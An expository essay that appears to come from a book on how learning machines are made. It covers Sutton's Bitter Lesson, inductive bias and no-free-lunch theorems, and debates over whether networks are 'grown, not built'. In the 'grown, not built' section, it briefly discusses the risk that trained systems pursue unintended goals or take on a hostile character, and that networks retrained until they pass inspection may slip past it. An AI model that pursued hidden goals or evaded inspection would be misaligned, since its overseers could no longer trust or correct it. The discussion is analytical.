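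Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears almost paranoid and "largely unjustified". By then computers had done far more good than harm. However, few computers in use in 1981 learned much, so their record was weak evidence about machines that learn. Samuel also noted that Wiener had been calm about automation in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain far less complex than the brain, and that progress in electronics had since overtaken this expectation. That is some reason to take Wiener's change of mind seriously.

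A researcher quoted in Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) gave probably the best short verdict on the claim that computers can do only what people program them to do. He said it is "indubitably true, and supports none of the implications" that people usually draw from it. He explained that a programmer can write a general procedure for adapting and still be unable to follow its consequences through millions of operations.

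### The bitter lesson

If makers can't foresee everything that learning will produce, they might prefer to build in as much of their own knowledge as possible. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that this has been a mistake throughout the history of AI. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, and he bases the lesson on four historical claims:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
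2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose its price halves every two years. By the end of a three-year project, the same money buys about 2.8 times as much computation, and careful use of expert knowledge may well improve results more than that increase does. After twenty years, the same money buys 1,024 times as much, and expert knowledge can hardly match the advantage of a method that can use the extra computation. Sutton accepts that researchers could in principle combine the two approaches, but he thinks that in practice the approaches compete for researchers' time, and that built-in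 knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, and some support his argument better than others. He presents Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Kasparov as a victory for massive search over human understanding of chess. But Deep Blue also relied on thousands of hand-tuned features, so it is a poor example of doing without human knowledge. Stockfish is a better example, because a neural network replaced the experts' concepts in its evaluation of positions while its search method stayed the same.

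In a 1970s speech recognition competition funded by DARPA, the US military research agency, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Later statistical systems still relied for decades on hand-written pronunciation dictionaries. Vision fits the lesson most closely, since learned features have largely replaced hand-designed ones such as SIFT.

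Whether built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way depends on the kind of knowledge. ECMWF's engineers improved their rainfall forecasts by adding a few lines of code that rule out negative rain. More data might make those lines unnecessary, but they are unlikely to hold the network back, because rainfall is never negative. A chess expert's opinion of a rook's value is only roughly right, so a program that must use it may be unable to improve past a certain point. Sutton mainly argues against building in approximate knowledge like this, which he calls "how we think we think".

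Cheaper computation also doesn't always bring more data. A Go program can use it to play more games against itself, but faster chips can't add to the record of past weather. The AIFS learned from about 44 years of that record at four states a day, or roughly 64,000 states. Computers can simulate more weather, but so far the simulations come mainly from physics equations. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for Sutton's lesson to apply, and what people should do about the rest. The lesson seems most reliable where trials are easy to run and a score measures what people want.

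Sutton also predicts in his essay that general methods will keep winning in the long run. He gives no date, so a defender can always call a success of built-in knowledge short-term. Researchers can test a more specific version of the prediction, that a given piece of built-in knowledge should become less useful as data and computation grow.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested something close to this in 2020 with the vision transformer, an image network without convolutional filters like AlexNet's. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when they trained it only on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million pictures, but better when they trained it on 300 million pictures from Google's JFT collection. This is good evidence for Sutton's argument, at least for one piece of built-in knowledge and one kind of task.

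### Why a learner needs assumptions

A learner needs some built-in assumptions. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell explained why in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. By "bias" he meant any reason, other than agreement with the training examples, for preferring one generalisation to another. This is now usually called inductive bias.

Suppose there are only three possible inputs, A, B and C, and each is labelled yes or no, so there are 2³ = 8 possible rules for labelling them. A learner sees that A is yes and B is no, which leaves two rules. One gives yes for C and the other gives no. If both are equally likely, the learner has an even chance of being right about C, whatever method it uses. More data doesn't help with the inputs that remain, because for each of them, exactly half of the rules that fit the data give yes.

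The junk filter had four possible inputs, and its two training messages covered two of them, so four rules fit:

| Rule | "Free", stranger | "Free", known sender | No "free", stranger | No "free", known sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk "free" from strangers | junk | keep | keep | keep |
| Junk everything from strangers | junk | keep | junk | keep |
| Keep only "free" from known senders | junk | keep | junk | junk |
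| Junk messages with exactly one of the two features | junk | keep | keep | junk |

The last rule is exclusive-or, which a single weighted sum can't express, so that candidate was excluded before training began. Training produced the rule that junks everything from strangers, but ten passes from other starting weights could have produced either of the remaining two. The choice of model and the starting weights therefore determined what happened to half of the possible inputs.

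David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996, and it became known as a *no-free-lunch theorem*. If every possible rule counts equally, all learners, including one that guesses at random, have the same average error on inputs they haven't seen. In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for search, so the theorems cover both methods Sutton recommends.

They don't refute him, however, because real tasks are not an even sample of all possible rules. Twenty yes-or-no features give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs and therefore 2 to the power of 1,048,576 rules. Programs of up to 1,000 bits can express fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them, so nearly all the rules in Wolpert's average are patternless lists of answers. Photographs and weather do have patterns, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and warm air arrives from somewhere nearby. A learner that expects such patterns can do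 well on many real tasks, and it does worse only on rules that hardly ever come up.

The theorems do show that a learning system needs something built in, and Sutton's essay is not entirely consistent about this. He wants researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries. But he also praises modern vision networks for using only convolution and certain invariances, and convolution builds in the simple idea that a feature useful in one corner of a picture is useful in the others.

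The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar objection about a week after Sutton's essay appeared. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) pointed out that people had designed this property into the networks. People also decided that each unit of the 2012 face network should cover a small region, and that DINOv3 should compute similar features for different pieces of one picture. Even the vision transformer divides a picture into square patches. The disagreement is therefore about how much to build in, and how soon more data can replace it.

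### Sutton on language models

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton disagreed that language models are the bitter lesson's greatest success, although they use a general method and enormous amounts of computation. He argued that they learn what people would say, rather than learning from the results of their own actions as animals do. He also argued that they have no goal in the world that would show whether an answer was right, and that they do not go on learning from ordinary use. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, because language models get their knowledge from human text.

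DeepMind's Go programs are the best precedent for this. The version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself and beat that version 100 games to 0.

Patel replied in a later essay that imitation and learning from experience work together. A system that starts with random actions may almost never earn a reward. If a task takes ten steps with ten options at each, random choices succeed once in ten billion attempts. If imitating people raises the chance of a correct step to 80%, about one attempt in nine succeeds, so there are successes for reinforcement learning to reward. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI work, added that animals don't start from nothing either, because evolution has prepared their brains. He compared training on text to a crude form of evolution.

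Both replies seem right about how to begin, and developers already combine the two methods. But the replies don't show that human text will still be an advantage later, and Go programs turned out not to need human examples. Go has an exact rule for who has won, however, so Sutton's forecast is more plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, than for advice to a friend.

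### "Grown, not built"

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies how neural networks work internally, likes to describe them as grown. In his comparison, the network's design is a scaffold and the objective is the light the plant grows towards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted him in 2025 as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". The popular version, "grown, not built", is a stronger claim because it rules out building altogether.

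Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longtime critics of AI development, draw a much stronger conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but not the mechanisms it produces. Different mechanisms can score well in training and then behave differently elsewhere, so they conclude that the makers of a very capable system can't choose what it will pursue. The book compares training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception and like sweeteners without calories. The further conclusion that everyone would die also depends on premises about how powerful such systems would become.

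In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott writes that engineers know what a language model is trained to do, how training changes each weight, and what arithmetic turns an input into a prediction. They can't predict which other abilities will appear, or say which parts of the network produce them. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to emit certain patterns of exhaust. The machine unexpectedly learns to drive as well, and its makers can inspect every cog without knowing which ones steer it.

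Researchers have identified some of the mechanisms inside trained models, such as the *induction circuit*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. In a text that began with "Ms Okafor called", it would make "Okafor" more likely the next time "Ms" appears. Researchers have found induction circuits in several models, but they have to look for such circuits after training, and they usually can't be certain they have understood everything a circuit does.

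The claim that different mechanisms can fit the same training is well supported. It was true of the junk filter's four rules. KataGo's evaluation worked in ordinary games but failed against rings of stones, and the insecure code examples were consistent with a model learning either a narrow habit or a hostile character.

The claim that people "can't choose" is harder to defend, because they engineer so much of the process. Removing pictures of faces from the training data largely removed the 2012 network's face detector. DINOv3's engineers repaired its features for small patches with almost no loss elsewhere, and Anthropic's researchers made a model much more honest by training it on reflections about written principles. Trott's discussion of the gardening metaphor suggests that engineers are like gardeners, who can't place each leaf but do choose the soil, seeds and water.

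The comparison with evolution has a similar flaw. Turing also compared the design of his child machine to evolution, but he expected an experimenter to work faster than evolution, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to correct it. But this depends on finding the cause, and ECMWF's engineers had to guess at a change that would remove the false rain from their forecasts.

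Better methods for looking inside networks would help with that. They would also let developers reject a network whose mechanisms look dangerous, even if nobody can specify the right mechanisms beforehand. Current methods reveal only part of what a large model computes. And if developers keep retraining until a network passes an inspection, they may end up with one that passes because the inspection misses something.

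How much this matters also depends on what a system can do. *Keep the Future Human* distinguishes narrow AI, such as a chess program, from general-purpose AI, where even the range of things a system does can be a surprise. The collision avoidance networks for drones can only score five pieces of advice, whatever mechanisms training produced in them. A language model that can run commands on a computer isn't limited to a short list of actions. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about this broader kind of system, so successes with small networks are only weak evidence against their conclusion. The failures of today's chatbots don't establish that conclusion either, since developers have found and corrected several of them.

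Trott thinks the metaphor quickly explains how people can make something they don't fully understand, but leaves out what they don't understand and why. Trott's plain version is that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but often don't know why it ends up doing other things or how it does them.

### Weights as code

Karpathy had offered a very different description in *Software 2.0*, a 2017 essay he published while at Tesla. Ordinary programs, which he called Software 1.0, are instructions that people write. In Software 2.0, people specify a goal, usually through a set of examples, and a rough skeleton of the program, which is the network's design. Optimisation then searches for weights that complete the program. The data and the design are the source code, and training compiles them, as a compiler turns a programmer's text into instructions a processor can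 run.

The description is right that weights do the work code used to do. Weights replaced Stockfish's chess concepts and, by Elon Musk's account, most of Tesla's hand-written driving code. It is also right that the programmer's new job is a kind of editing, since Tesla's engineers change how the car treats stop signs by changing the examples it learns from. Karpathy also listed practical advantages. For example, a typical network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, so its running time is easy to predict. He acknowledged that people often can't tell how a network works, and that it can fail in ways nobody expects.

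The comparison with a compiler is misleading, though. A programming language's rules define what each line means, and a correct compiler preserves that meaning, but training data have no such meaning for inputs they don't cover. Two networks that start from different random weights can train on the same examples, agree on nearly all of them, and disagree about a new one, without either being a faulty translation. Small repairs are also harder to make in a network than in a program. When Bun's developers found 64 where the program needed 2,048, they changed one number. An engineer can change one weight just as easily, but usually doesn't know which weight to change or what else that would affect.

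Optimisation can produce readable results. AlphaEvolve found Google's rule for assigning jobs to machines through an automatic search, and the rule is short enough to check by hand. Weights are hard to read because there are so many of them and each affects many behaviours, whatever procedure set them.
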